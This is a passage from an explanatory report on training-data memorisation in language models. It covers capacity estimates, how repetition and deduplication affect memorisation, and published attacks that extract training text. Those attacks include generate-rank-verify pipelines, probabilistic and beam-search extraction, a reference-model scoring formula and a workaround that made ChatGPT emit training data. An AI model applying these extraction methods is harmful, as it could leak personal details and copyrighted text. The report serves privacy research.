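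The proofs also assume that different kinds are independent, which is much less realistic. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for natural language, although they expect weaker versions of their result to hold without it. Web pages share grammar, common phrases and general facts, so much of an unfamiliar page is predictable from other pages. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) likewise says it is unclear how well these theoretical settings represent typical datasets.

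The theorems also apply only to models close to the best achievable accuracy. The image classifiers that Feldman wanted to explain typically label 95% to 100% of their training images correctly. Pretrained language models fit their training text much less closely, with average losses of around 1.7. A model can avoid memorising a rare page by predicting it badly. The theory is therefore a good reason to expect language models to memorise some rare text, but it gives no estimate of how much.

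### Measuring capacity with random strings

A model's capacity also limits how much it can memorise. Morris and colleagues measured this capacity by training small models on random strings and counting the bits of unintended memorisation. Random strings contain no general patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 64 × log₂(2,048) = 704 bits. The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and had 100,000 to 20 million parameters.

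Models with enough capacity memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, stored 25.1 million bits, enough for about 35,700 strings. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The models were trained on these datasets for far more passes than is usual in pretraining. Training lasted a million steps with 2,048 strings in each, so each string in a dataset of 35,700 would appear about 57,000 times. One model stored about 18% less than its capacity when trained on 4 million strings (about 500 passes), and about 45% less when trained on 8 million (about 250 passes). Morris and colleagues expected both totals to rise with more training. A single pass would probably leave a model well short of 3.6 bits per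 parameter.

They then trained models on deduplicated web text, which does contain general patterns. As the amount of data approached a model's capacity, the model became worse at predicting unseen text, but it improved quickly once the data exceeded that capacity. This pattern, in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again, is called double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples, which leads it to learn general patterns.

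This appears to conflict with Feldman's theory that memorisation improves accuracy on new data, but both could be true if a model learned general patterns for common text and used some of its capacity to memorise rare examples. The capacity experiments measured totals and averages, so they cannot show whether models do this.

### Other estimates of capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer, and in most experiments varied the wording each time a fact appeared. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. These figures measure knowledge a model can use to answer questions, though it may not be able to reproduce any biography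 word for word.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that junk data reduces a model's capacity to store useful facts. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for useful facts that appeared 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 for those that appeared 1,000 times. Web data contains much text with little factual content, so pretrained models may store rare facts much less efficiently than models in clean experiments.

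Estimates from 2026 vary more widely. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues but used random labels, and found a capacity of about 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers can train instead of the whole model. An adapter for the model Qwen2.5-1.5B stored at least 2 bits per parameter.

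The adapters on several smaller models had memorised no measurable amount of the largest dataset after 16,000 training steps. They had learned the overall statistics of the random tokens but had not stored any particular string. A model trained on more data than it can store therefore may not fill its capacity, at least when training is short.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the idea that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts, for up to 40,000 passes over the data, and searched extensively for the best training settings. The number of facts a model could recall perfectly grew exponentially with its width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. They attribute earlier findings of proportional growth to short training and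 limited tuning.

The parameter count, however, leaves out the embedding table, which holds a trained list of numbers for every entity and grew with the number of facts. A 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits of information, so the number of stored facts can keep growing exponentially with the counted parameters only if the table holds most of the facts. A pretrained language model has a fixed vocabulary and cannot expand its table like this, so the result is weak evidence that large models can store far more than the other estimates imply.

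### The sum for a pretrained model

Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits

28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

If the model divided its capacity equally across its training data, a 50-token passage would get about 0.1 bits. A loss of 1.7 corresponds to about 2.5 bits per token, so 3 bits per token is a reasonable assumption for text that the model has not memorised. Storing the passage exactly would then take 150 bits, so the model cannot store the average passage. Even if it used its entire capacity for exact text, it would have room for only 0.06% of its training data.

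A book of 100,000 tokens, at the same 3 bits per token, needs 300,000 bits. That is about 1,600 times its equal share of the capacity, but only about a hundred-thousandth of the total. The model could store a thousand such books in about 1% of its capacity. A model can therefore store a few works completely even when its average capacity per work is far too small to do so for all of them.

Neither conclusion depends much on which estimate of capacity is right:

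| Bits per parameter | Total capacity | Bits per training token | Share of capacity needed for the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (facts seen 100 times) | 8 billion bits | 0.0005 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 2 (facts seen 1,000 times) | 16 billion bits | 0.001 | 1 in 53,000 |
| 3.6 (random strings) | 28.8 billion bits | 0.002 | 1 in 96,000 |
| 16 (the most that a 16-bit parameter can hold) | 128 billion bits | 0.009 | 1 in 427,000 |

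The extraction results for Wikipedia also fit within these limits. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or roughly 6 billion tokens. Cooper and colleagues found that 2.64% of it was memorised. Storing that share exactly would take about 0.5 billion bits, or 0.4% of the capacity of a 32-billion-parameter model at 3.6 bits per parameter.

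## How repetition and multiple epochs affect memorisation

The random strings in the capacity experiments appeared hundreds or thousands of times in training. Most pretraining text appears far less often, but a developer may train on some sources several times, and some passages appear thousands of times within a single source.

### How often pretraining repeats its data

*GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the report on an early open 20-billion-parameter model, describes training for a single epoch as standard practice over the previous two years. GPT-3 was an exception because OpenAI sampled the high-quality parts of its data more heavily. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that most developers trained for one epoch until 2024 but have since begun to reuse data because models have grown faster than the supply of good text.

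Scarcity affects each source separately:

passes over a source = tokens that the run draws from it ÷ unique tokens in it

Suppose a developer wants mathematics to make up 5% of a 10-trillion-token training run, but has only 50 billion tokens of good mathematical text. The run needs 500 billion, so the model trains on the mathematical text ten times. If the other 95% comes from a pool of 20 trillion tokens of web text, the run uses less than half of that pool and repeats none of it.

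The figures that Zuo and colleagues collected from training reports fit this pattern. Olmo 3's developers capped repetition at four to seven passes, depending on the source. The developers of SmolLM2, a small open model, repeated mathematics about ten times, by which point the benefit had levelled off. Microsoft trained Phi-4 on synthetic text, written by other models, for up to 12 passes. Counts for books and code are harder to find.

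A common rule of thumb is to train on the same data at most four times. It comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which found that up to four passes over the same data are almost as useful as fresh data. Further passes can still help, though less. Models of 146 million parameters trained on only 100 million unique tokens performed best after 59 epochs. Developers who have run out of good text therefore have a reason to repeat it more than four times.

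The limit on useful repetition may be higher still if other text separates the repeats. Zuo and colleagues trained a model of 100 million parameters on 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics mixed with varying amounts of web text. Its score on a mathematics test peaked after about 30 passes with very little web text and after about 175 with more. They did not check whether the model could reproduce the repeated text.

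Training goes over some selected sources many times, but not most web text. Developers are likely to repeat more selected sources as good text runs short.

### Duplicates as extra epochs

Copies within the dataset multiply these numbers:

times the model sees a text = passes over its source × copies in that source

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four English datasets for duplicated text. To find exact repeats, they sorted every position in a dataset alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts identical passages next to each other, so one pass through the list finds every shared run of 50 tokens or more. To find near-duplicates, they compared the sets of five-token sequences in different documents and kept the pairs that needed few edits to match.

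| Dataset | Documents with a near-duplicate | Tokens inside an exact repeat |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B (single sentences from news) | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 0.39% | 2.76% |

LM1B has few exact repeats because most of its sentences are shorter than 50 tokens. C4 and RealNews had already had some duplicates removed, but the methods used missed pages that differ in a few words. Many of these pages were machine-generated, such as flight advertisements that differ only in their cities and dates. In RealNews and LM1B, many near-duplicates were the same article on several news sites.

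Duplicates in C4 are very unevenly distributed. Most groups of near-duplicates contained just two documents, but 280 groups had more than 5,000 and the largest had 250,933. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times, so one epoch over C4 repeats it as often as 61,036 epochs would if it appeared only once.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured the effects of copies and epochs separately. They generated large amounts of text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each training sequence appeared in that text. A sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. Doubling the number of epochs made sequences appear about three times as often, however many copies they had.

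A rough calculation from these two results suggests that an extra copy and an extra epoch have similar effects, once the change in frequency is accounted for. If ten times the copies gives 1,000 times the output, doubling the copies gives about eight times. A model that simply matched the frequencies in its data would produce twice as much, so the excess is a factor of four. Doubling the epochs leaves the frequencies unchanged, so the whole factor of three is excess.

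This evidence is observational, however. Text with many copies includes licences, menus and other boilerplate, which may be easier to learn than ordinary prose.

### The relations found in 2022

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, produced the best-known figures on this question. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on sequences from its training data, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile. Each test gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of a sequence and checked whether greedy decoding produced those 50 exactly. They found three relations:

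- **Model size.** A model with ten times as many parameters completed 19 percentage points more of the sequences.
- **Duplication.** The share completed rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added roughly the same number of points.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model completed 33% of the sequences from a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% from a prompt of 450.

These percentages do not describe the Pile as a whole, because the researchers chose many sequences with hundreds of copies. In a random sample, the largest GPT-Neo model completed about 7% of sequences even with a prompt of 950 tokens. GPT-2 XL, which had not trained on the Pile, completed about 2%. From this comparison, the researchers estimated that the GPT-Neo model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

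The same comparison supports the link between model size and memorisation. On the sample of sequences with many copies, GPT-2 completed about 6% and a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Larger GPT-2 models did not do much better than smaller ones, so the increase with size cannot be explained by larger models being better at prediction in general.

Memorisation was less regularly related to the number of copies in other models. T5, a Google model that learns by filling in blanks, did better on sequences with 138 to 158 copies than on those with 159 to 196. Most of the sequences in the first group were blank space, which is easy to predict. A 66-billion-parameter model from Meta's OPT family completed less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. The OPT model's training data overlapped with the Pile but was not identical to it, and Meta had deduplicated it. The direction of these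 relations is more reliable than the numbers, which depend on the dataset and the model family.

### What deduplication changed

If copies cause memorisation, removing them should reduce it. Three groups tested this with different measures:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Effect of deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Share of unprompted output copied from the training data | About 10 times lower, from over 1% |
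| Kandpal and colleagues | Distinct 400-character training sequences in a million generated samples | About 20 times fewer |
| Carlini and colleagues | Sequences with fewer than 35 copies that the model completed from a prompt | 1.2%, down from 3.6% |

All three used the 1.5-billion-parameter models that Lee and colleagues had trained on C4, so their matching results are not independent. The reduction was smallest when the researchers gave the model the beginning of a passage. Deduplication appears to make models much less likely to recite training text spontaneously, but to protect that text less against someone who already has part of it.

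Carlini and colleagues also found that deduplication stopped helping for sequences with more than about 100 copies in the original data. They suggest that such text has many variants, and that the deduplication missed some of them.

*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) tested how much near-duplicates contribute to memorisation by planting artificial sequences in the training data and measuring how well a membership attack could detect them. The attack's AUC was 0.59 with a single copy of a sequence and 0.90 with ten exact copies. Replacing four tokens in the copies reduced the AUC to 0.87, which preserved about 90% of the gain from the extra copies. Replacing 32 tokens, about a third of the sequence, reduced it to 0.68, which preserved about 30% of the gain.

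A near-duplicate therefore adds a large fraction of the memorisation that an exact copy would. The researchers also spread the replacements evenly so that deduplication software would find fewer long matches, and the model still memorised the sequences to a significant degree.

### The Hubble experiment

To separate the effect of repetition from that of the text itself, researchers have to choose at random which texts to repeat. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) did this in pretraining.

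Researchers trained eight models, two for each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters) and amount of deduplicated web text (100 billion or 500 billion tokens). In each pair, they trained one model on the web text alone and the other on the same text with insertions. The insertions included passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies of invented people, chat logs and questions from standard AI tests.

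They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer texts at the higher counts. Before training, they searched for existing matches and removed 7,540 web documents. They then inserted each copy between two ordinary documents, separated by the usual end-of-document markers. The copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger, and the models did as well on general tests as models trained without the insertions.

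Because the assignment is random, a text with 256 copies is on average no easier to predict than a text with none. Any consistent difference in loss must come from the copies. The table gives the AUC when loss alone is used to tell inserted texts from texts with zero copies, for models trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Text and model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
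| Book passages, 1B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Book passages, 8B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Biographies, 1B | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Biographies, 8B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Book passages, 8B without insertions | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The last row shows how much the score varies by chance, because that model never trained on any of the passages. It ranges from 0.49 to 0.55, so the 0.54 for a single copy of a book passage is not evidence of memorisation. By 64 copies, the larger model's score separates the two groups almost perfectly.

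Within the range the table covers, having eight times as many parameters had roughly the same effect as having four times as many copies. For book passages, the 8B model scored the same with 16 copies as the 1B model did with 64, and the biographies show a similar shift.

A model must see more copies of a passage to recite it word for word than to show a detectable change in loss. In the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered its loss. A second test gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it produced the next 100 exactly. This test showed a difference only at 16 copies or more. Sixteen copies of a biography were also enough for the model to supply a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy, if the attacker already knew most of the rest. The attack was much less effective when the attacker knew only the person's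 name.

Test questions were more sensitive. In the 100-billion-token runs, accuracy on three of the standard tests rose after the models trained on a single copy of a question and its answer. The models mostly did not improve on similar questions they had not seen, which suggests they had learned the particular answers rather than the skill.

#### Corpus size

Both corpora contained the same inserted texts, repeated the same number of times. On nearly all the tests, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger. Wei and colleagues call this dilution, and conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. They recommend training on more data as one way to reduce memorisation of sensitive text.

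Diluting sensitive text with extra data works only if the extra data does not contain the same text. A larger web crawl may well include more copies of a leaked document, in which case the document's relative frequency might not fall.

#### Timing

Six more 1B-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens, received the inserted copies during only one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorisation of them on the researchers' tests. When they all came in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the copies were spread over the whole run.

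Squeezing the copies into a quarter of the run also puts them closer together, so the comparison with the evenly spread run mixes the effects of timing and spacing. The comparison between the first and last quarters avoids this problem because the spacing is the same. Saved versions of the models confirm that the early texts were learned and then lost. For texts with 256 copies, memorisation rose until the copies stopped, then declined.

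Wei and colleagues therefore suggest placing sensitive data early in training. Like dilution, this depends on the same text not appearing again later.

#### Paraphrases

Another pair of models was trained on different paraphrases of each biography instead of repeated copies. Given the rest of a biography, the 8B model still picked out a missing detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. Given only the person's name, it did better than the exact-copy model. Removing verbatim duplicates can therefore stop a model from reciting a text without stopping it from learning and revealing the facts.

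#### A second controlled experiment

von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, obtained similar results with 3-billion-parameter models trained on about 103 billion tokens. They repeated long excerpts from books between 1 and 128 times, then gave the model 100 tokens from a random place in an excerpt and calculated the probability of the next 32. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%. For the model with ordinary training, 3,279 of about 337,000 passages qualified, or 1%. Extraction was rare at low counts and rose with repetition, with diminishing returns.

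The form of the repeats also mattered. A second model was trained to predict a missing middle section of each excerpt from the text on both sides, with the excerpt split at different points in each repeat. Only 2,230 passages were extractable from this model, although at 128 repeats more were extractable from it than from the first. Excerpts were also easier to extract from their beginnings than from random places, so the 1% would have been higher if the test passages had come from the beginnings. Repetition has a similar effect in fine-tuning. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) found that models learned invented documents word for word over successive epochs.

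### Forgetting between exposures

The effects of dilution and timing both suggest that a model partly forgets a text between copies. On average, a text with 256 copies appears every 390 million tokens in Hubble's smaller corpus and every 2 billion in the larger one. With 16 copies, the gaps are about 6 billion and 31 billion tokens.

Zuo and colleagues measured how quickly this forgetting happens. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on web text without repeats, then compared its loss on text it had seen at different points earlier in training with its loss on unseen text. The advantage on seen text peaked after about 150 million further tokens and mostly disappeared between 1 billion and 5 billion. The pattern was the same for checkpoints saved after 20 billion and 500 billion tokens.

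The 8B Hubble model still showed clear signs of having memorised passages that appeared only once every 31 billion tokens. Either larger models forget more slowly, or each exposure has a small lasting effect that adds up.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked at the cause of forgetting. They write the effect of one training step on a given text as

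change in loss = −(sensitivity of the text's loss to the parameters) × (size of the step) × cos(angle)

The angle is between the step and the direction that would lower the text's loss fastest. If the two point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the model gets better at predicting the text. If they point in opposite directions, the cosine is −1 and the model gets worse. At right angles the cosine is 0 and the step makes no difference.

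They applied this to Pythia, a family of open models with published training data, and compared four groups of 32 texts. Two groups contained memorised texts, one with more than five copies in the training data and one with five or fewer. The other two contained texts with similar numbers of copies that the model had not memorised. These are the results for the 1-billion-parameter model in later training:

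| Texts | Cosine with the step from the text itself | Cosine with steps from other data |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised, more than five copies | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative |
| Memorised, five copies or fewer | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Not memorised | About 0.18 | Near zero |

Training on a memorised text was thus unusually effective at lowering the model's loss on that text. For memorised texts with many copies, training on other data kept raising the loss, and the model needed further copies to lower it again. Other data had little effect on the loss for memorised texts with few copies, so the model could retain them without repetition. Other data raised the loss less in larger models, which fits the finding that larger models forget less.

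This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence from the rare texts is incomplete. Their loss was already lower than that of the non-memorised texts after 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. If the data is in random order, a text with at most five copies has at most a 5% chance of appearing that early, so most of the early advantage must have another source. The texts may have been easier to predict or had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data. Carlini and colleagues also noticed that the rare sequences their largest model could complete tended to be easy ones.

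The study is also technically limited because Eichin and colleagues simulated training steps from saved versions of the models, left out one component of the real updates, and tested no model larger than 6.9 billion parameters.

### Whether the risk is overrated

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, argue that researchers worry too much about verbatim recall of pretraining data, especially text that appeared fewer than four times. They classified nearly half of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy as being about training-data leakage. They see more pressing dangers in companies that collect users' conversations, AI agents that leak private documents, and models that infer or piece together personal details. They still consider memorisation in fine-tuning a real risk.

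Some researchers give three reasons for discounting pretraining. Large datasets, large batches and few epochs dilute the influence of each text. Exact extraction usually requires substantial repetition. Models also memorise little early in training, because they don't yet know language well enough, and little late in training, because by then they store general patterns instead of exact text.

The evidence supports the first two reasons well. In Hubble, training on one copy of a book passage barely changed the model's loss on it, and exact recall of Wikipedia passages required about 16 copies even in the smaller corpus. Kandpal and colleagues and von Arx and Dieudonné also found that models rarely reproduce text they were trained on only once or a few times.

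The third reason is weaker. Hubble's models retained the most from the last quarter of training, when they were most fluent. This is partly because they had less time to forget, and Zuo and colleagues found that a newly seen text left the same trace early and late in training. Their model was small and had a constant learning rate, so the question remains open for larger models.

A more practical difficulty is knowing which texts a model has seen fewer than four times. A page that appears once in the training data passes that limit if the developer trains on its source for seven epochs, and a document that appears only once verbatim may have dozens of near-duplicates. Sensitive strings are not necessarily rare either. Mireshghallah and Li themselves cite a search of a 2024 web archive that found about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, 63% of them on more than one page.

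Their argument is also about verbatim recall, but a model can reveal information without repeating its training text word for word. Hubble's models learned some test answers from a single copy, and personal details from paraphrases.

It is also uncertain how far the thresholds apply to the largest current models. More parameters lower the number of copies needed for memorisation, and more training data raises it. Hubble's largest run used 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, while some recent models have trillions of parameters and train on more than 30 trillion tokens. The experiment shows the direction of each effect but covers too small a range to predict which is stronger at that scale.

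## Extracting training text from pretrained models

In most experiments on repetition, the researchers knew the training data and looked for particular passages. An outsider often has only the finished model and has to work out which parts of its output are copied from the training data.

### Generate, rank and verify

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) did this with GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. OpenAI had released the model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, but not its training data. The researchers worked in three stages:

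1. They generated 200,000 passages with each of three sampling methods. Two methods started without a prompt, and the third started from short snippets of web pages.
2. They ranked the passages by six measures of how likely each was to be a copy. The simplest was the model's loss. Because loss is also low for repetitive text, other measures compared it with the loss of a smaller model, or with how far an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the passage.
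3. They took 100 passages from each of the 18 combinations of method and measure, and searched the web for matches. OpenAI then helped them check the candidates against the training data.

Of these 1,800 passages, 604 contained memorised training text. Many were news stories, software licences or log files, and 32 included contact details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

The 604 passages are about a third of those the researchers checked, but only 0.1% of those they generated. Neither figure measures how much of its training data GPT-2 memorised. The first is high because the ranking had already selected the passages most likely to be copies, and the second is low because the researchers did not check the other 598,200.

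Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the checking. They generated far more text from open models such as Pythia and GPT-Neo, searched the published training data for exact matches of at least 50 tokens, and concluded that an attacker could recover gigabytes of that data. For models whose training data is secret, they searched about nine terabytes of public web text instead. This search misses any copied text that isn't in those nine terabytes, so its counts are minimums.

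They also tested ChatGPT. Giving a chat product the start of a passage usually reveals little, because developers train it to answer users rather than continue their text. The researchers found a way around that training, which made the model produce training data about 150 times as often as in normal use. They recovered over 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report in *Extracting books from production language models* that the longest was slightly over 4,000 characters. The low rate in normal use therefore reflected how the product behaved more than how much the model had memorised.

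### How many tries it takes

The usual test of discoverable extraction allows one greedy attempt per passage. Real products usually sample their output, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed measuring the probability that a model will produce the passage when sampled. This takes no more computation than the usual test.

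If a passage has probability p on each independent try, the chance of producing it at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 90% chance, n has to be about 2.3 ÷ p when p is small. The table applies this to a continuation of 50 tokens:

| Probability of the whole continuation | Average probability per token (geometric mean) | Tries for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 0.87 | 2,300 |
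| 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 230,000 |
| 10⁻²¹ | 0.38 | 2.3 × 10²¹ |

At a thousand tries per second, the last row would take about 73 billion years, over five times the age of the universe. An average probability of 0.38 per token is still fairly good prediction. The loss of 1.7 given earlier for a recent model at the end of pretraining corresponds to 0.18 per token, or about 10⁻³⁷ for 50 tokens. A passage with probability 10⁻²¹ can therefore be far more probable than is typical for the model and still be too improbable to obtain by sampling.

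How easily a text can be extracted depends as much on its length as on how well the model has memorised it. At an average probability of 0.79 per token, a 10-token continuation has a probability of about 0.1, so only 22 tries are needed for a 90% chance of generating it at least once.

The number of tries can understate the difficulty for an attacker, who may not know the passage and would then have to recognise it among 230,000 different outputs. It can also overstate the difficulty, because some search methods find low-probability passages with much less computation than sampling. Even low probabilities can matter to developers of popular products, because their users send so many prompts. If users sent the opening of a passage with p = 10⁻⁵ a million times, the product would complete it verbatim about ten times, unless a filter stopped it.

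### Copies with small errors

Exact matching counts a continuation as a failure if a single comma is different. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, illustrate the problem with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B, an older model from Meta. Three of the model's possible continuations were:

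| Continuation | Probability |
|---|---|
| The one chosen by greedy decoding, with small errors | 0.1477 |
| The exact text | 0.1431 |
| Another version with small errors | 0.0671 |

The usual test counts this as a failure because the greedy continuation is slightly wrong. Based on its probability, the model would produce the exact text about once in seven tries. The three probabilities sum to 0.3579, so the model would produce the passage, exactly or with small errors, in more than a third of tries.

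The total probability that a model generates a passage or a near-copy of it is hard to compute because there are so many near-copies. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has over a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens. Sampling avoids listing them, but a reliable estimate for a passage with a total probability of 0.001 needs about 100,000 samples.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues instead used a form of beam search. At each step, the program extends each of 20 partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of the final continuations that are close enough to the original, for example within five token edits. The sum can be too low, because the search misses some variants, but never too high. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

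For 1.42% of Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 32B had at least a 0.1% chance of producing the passage exactly. The share rose to 2.57% when small errors were allowed. Some passages had zero probability of being reproduced exactly but a probability over 0.85 of being reproduced with small errors. This can happen when the model samples only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. If one token of the original is not among them, the model cannot produce an exact copy, however reliably it reproduces the rest.

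### Partly memorised text

A near-verbatim copy of training text does not show the attacker which details are wrong, which matters if one of them is a digit in an identity number. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri tried to recover the exact text in such cases.

They first counted how many tokens in a continuation were not the model's first choice, given the correct text up to that point. They tested Pythia 6.9B on the last 10 tokens of 7,000 training texts from seven sources. The model's first choice was right for all 10 tokens in 10.5% of the texts, for nine tokens in 8.2% and for eight tokens in 10.6%. The model did best on computer code, where its first choice was right for all 10 tokens in over 40% of the texts.

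To correct the errors, they compared the target with a much smaller reference model, which should have memorised less. At each step, their method considers the target's 20 most probable tokens and chooses the one with the highest score:

score = 2 × target probability ÷ (1.5 × reference probability + 0.5)

With invented probabilities, the choice might look like this:

| Possible next token | Target probability | Reference probability | Target ÷ reference | Score |
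|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common word | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| The word in the training text | 0.4 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.55 |
| An unlikely word | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 0.004 |

Greedy decoding picks the common word. Dividing one probability by the other picks the unlikely word, because the ratio of two tiny numbers can be very large. This may be why the simple ratio recovered almost nothing in the experiments. Adding 0.5 to the denominator keeps the ratio small when both probabilities are tiny, so the score picks the right word.

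The gains were small, with the method recovering 9.1% of the continuations with one wrong token and 0.2% of those with two. It also recovered only 87.1% of the continuations that greedy decoding had got right, because it introduced errors into the rest. Multiplying these averages by the shares above suggests that the method would recover about 9.9% of all continuations, compared with 10.5% for greedy decoding. It is therefore more useful alongside greedy decoding than as a replacement. It also needs token probabilities, so a developer can block it by not returning them.

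Chen and Shokri describe the remaining 89.5% of the texts as partly memorised, but that label is too broad. They tested only training texts, and a model can predict many tokens in text it has never seen. In the Wikipedia experiment described earlier, Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B produced all 10 tokens correctly for nearly 2% of the unseen passages, and getting only some of the 10 right is much easier. Most of Chen and Shokri's texts had four or more wrong tokens, so ordinary prediction could explain the correct tokens in many of them.

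Longer continuations with a single error are better evidence of memorisation. With 50 tokens instead of 10, the method still recovered 6.0% of these from Pythia 2.8B. Getting 49 of 50 tokens right is much harder to explain by general knowledge of English, although repetitive code or boilerplate could account for some cases.

### Two hundred books

A book is long enough to show how memorisation varies within a single work. Researchers tested 14 models with downloadable weights for memorisation of 200 books from Books3, a collection of about 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. They chose half the books at random and the rest by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

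The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book in small steps. At each step, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability it assigned to the next 50. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one 50-token continuation whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. All three models had trained on Books3.

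| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

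The choice of threshold can more than double the result. The headline figure in Understanding AI's article *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* is close to the coverage at a 50% threshold. Someone who made a few hundred attempts per passage could extract about twice as much.

The researchers' main threshold was even lower, at 0.1%. They checked it on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 was trained. In one of these, a novel, only the copyright notice and well-known quotations had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵. A probability of 0.1% is a trillion times higher, so a passage that reaches it is very unlikely to do so just because its text is predictable.

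At 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised essentially all of the first Harry Potter book and of George Orwell's *1984*. Coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books, but above 10% for many. *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly chosen books, had 49.1% coverage. For the same book, coverage was 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B, which are models of similar size from other companies. Newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones of similar size.

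Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who worked on the study, told Understanding AI that the researchers had expected much less replication, "on the order of one or two percent".

Prompt length also made a large difference. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Low coverage with a short prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has not stored a book.

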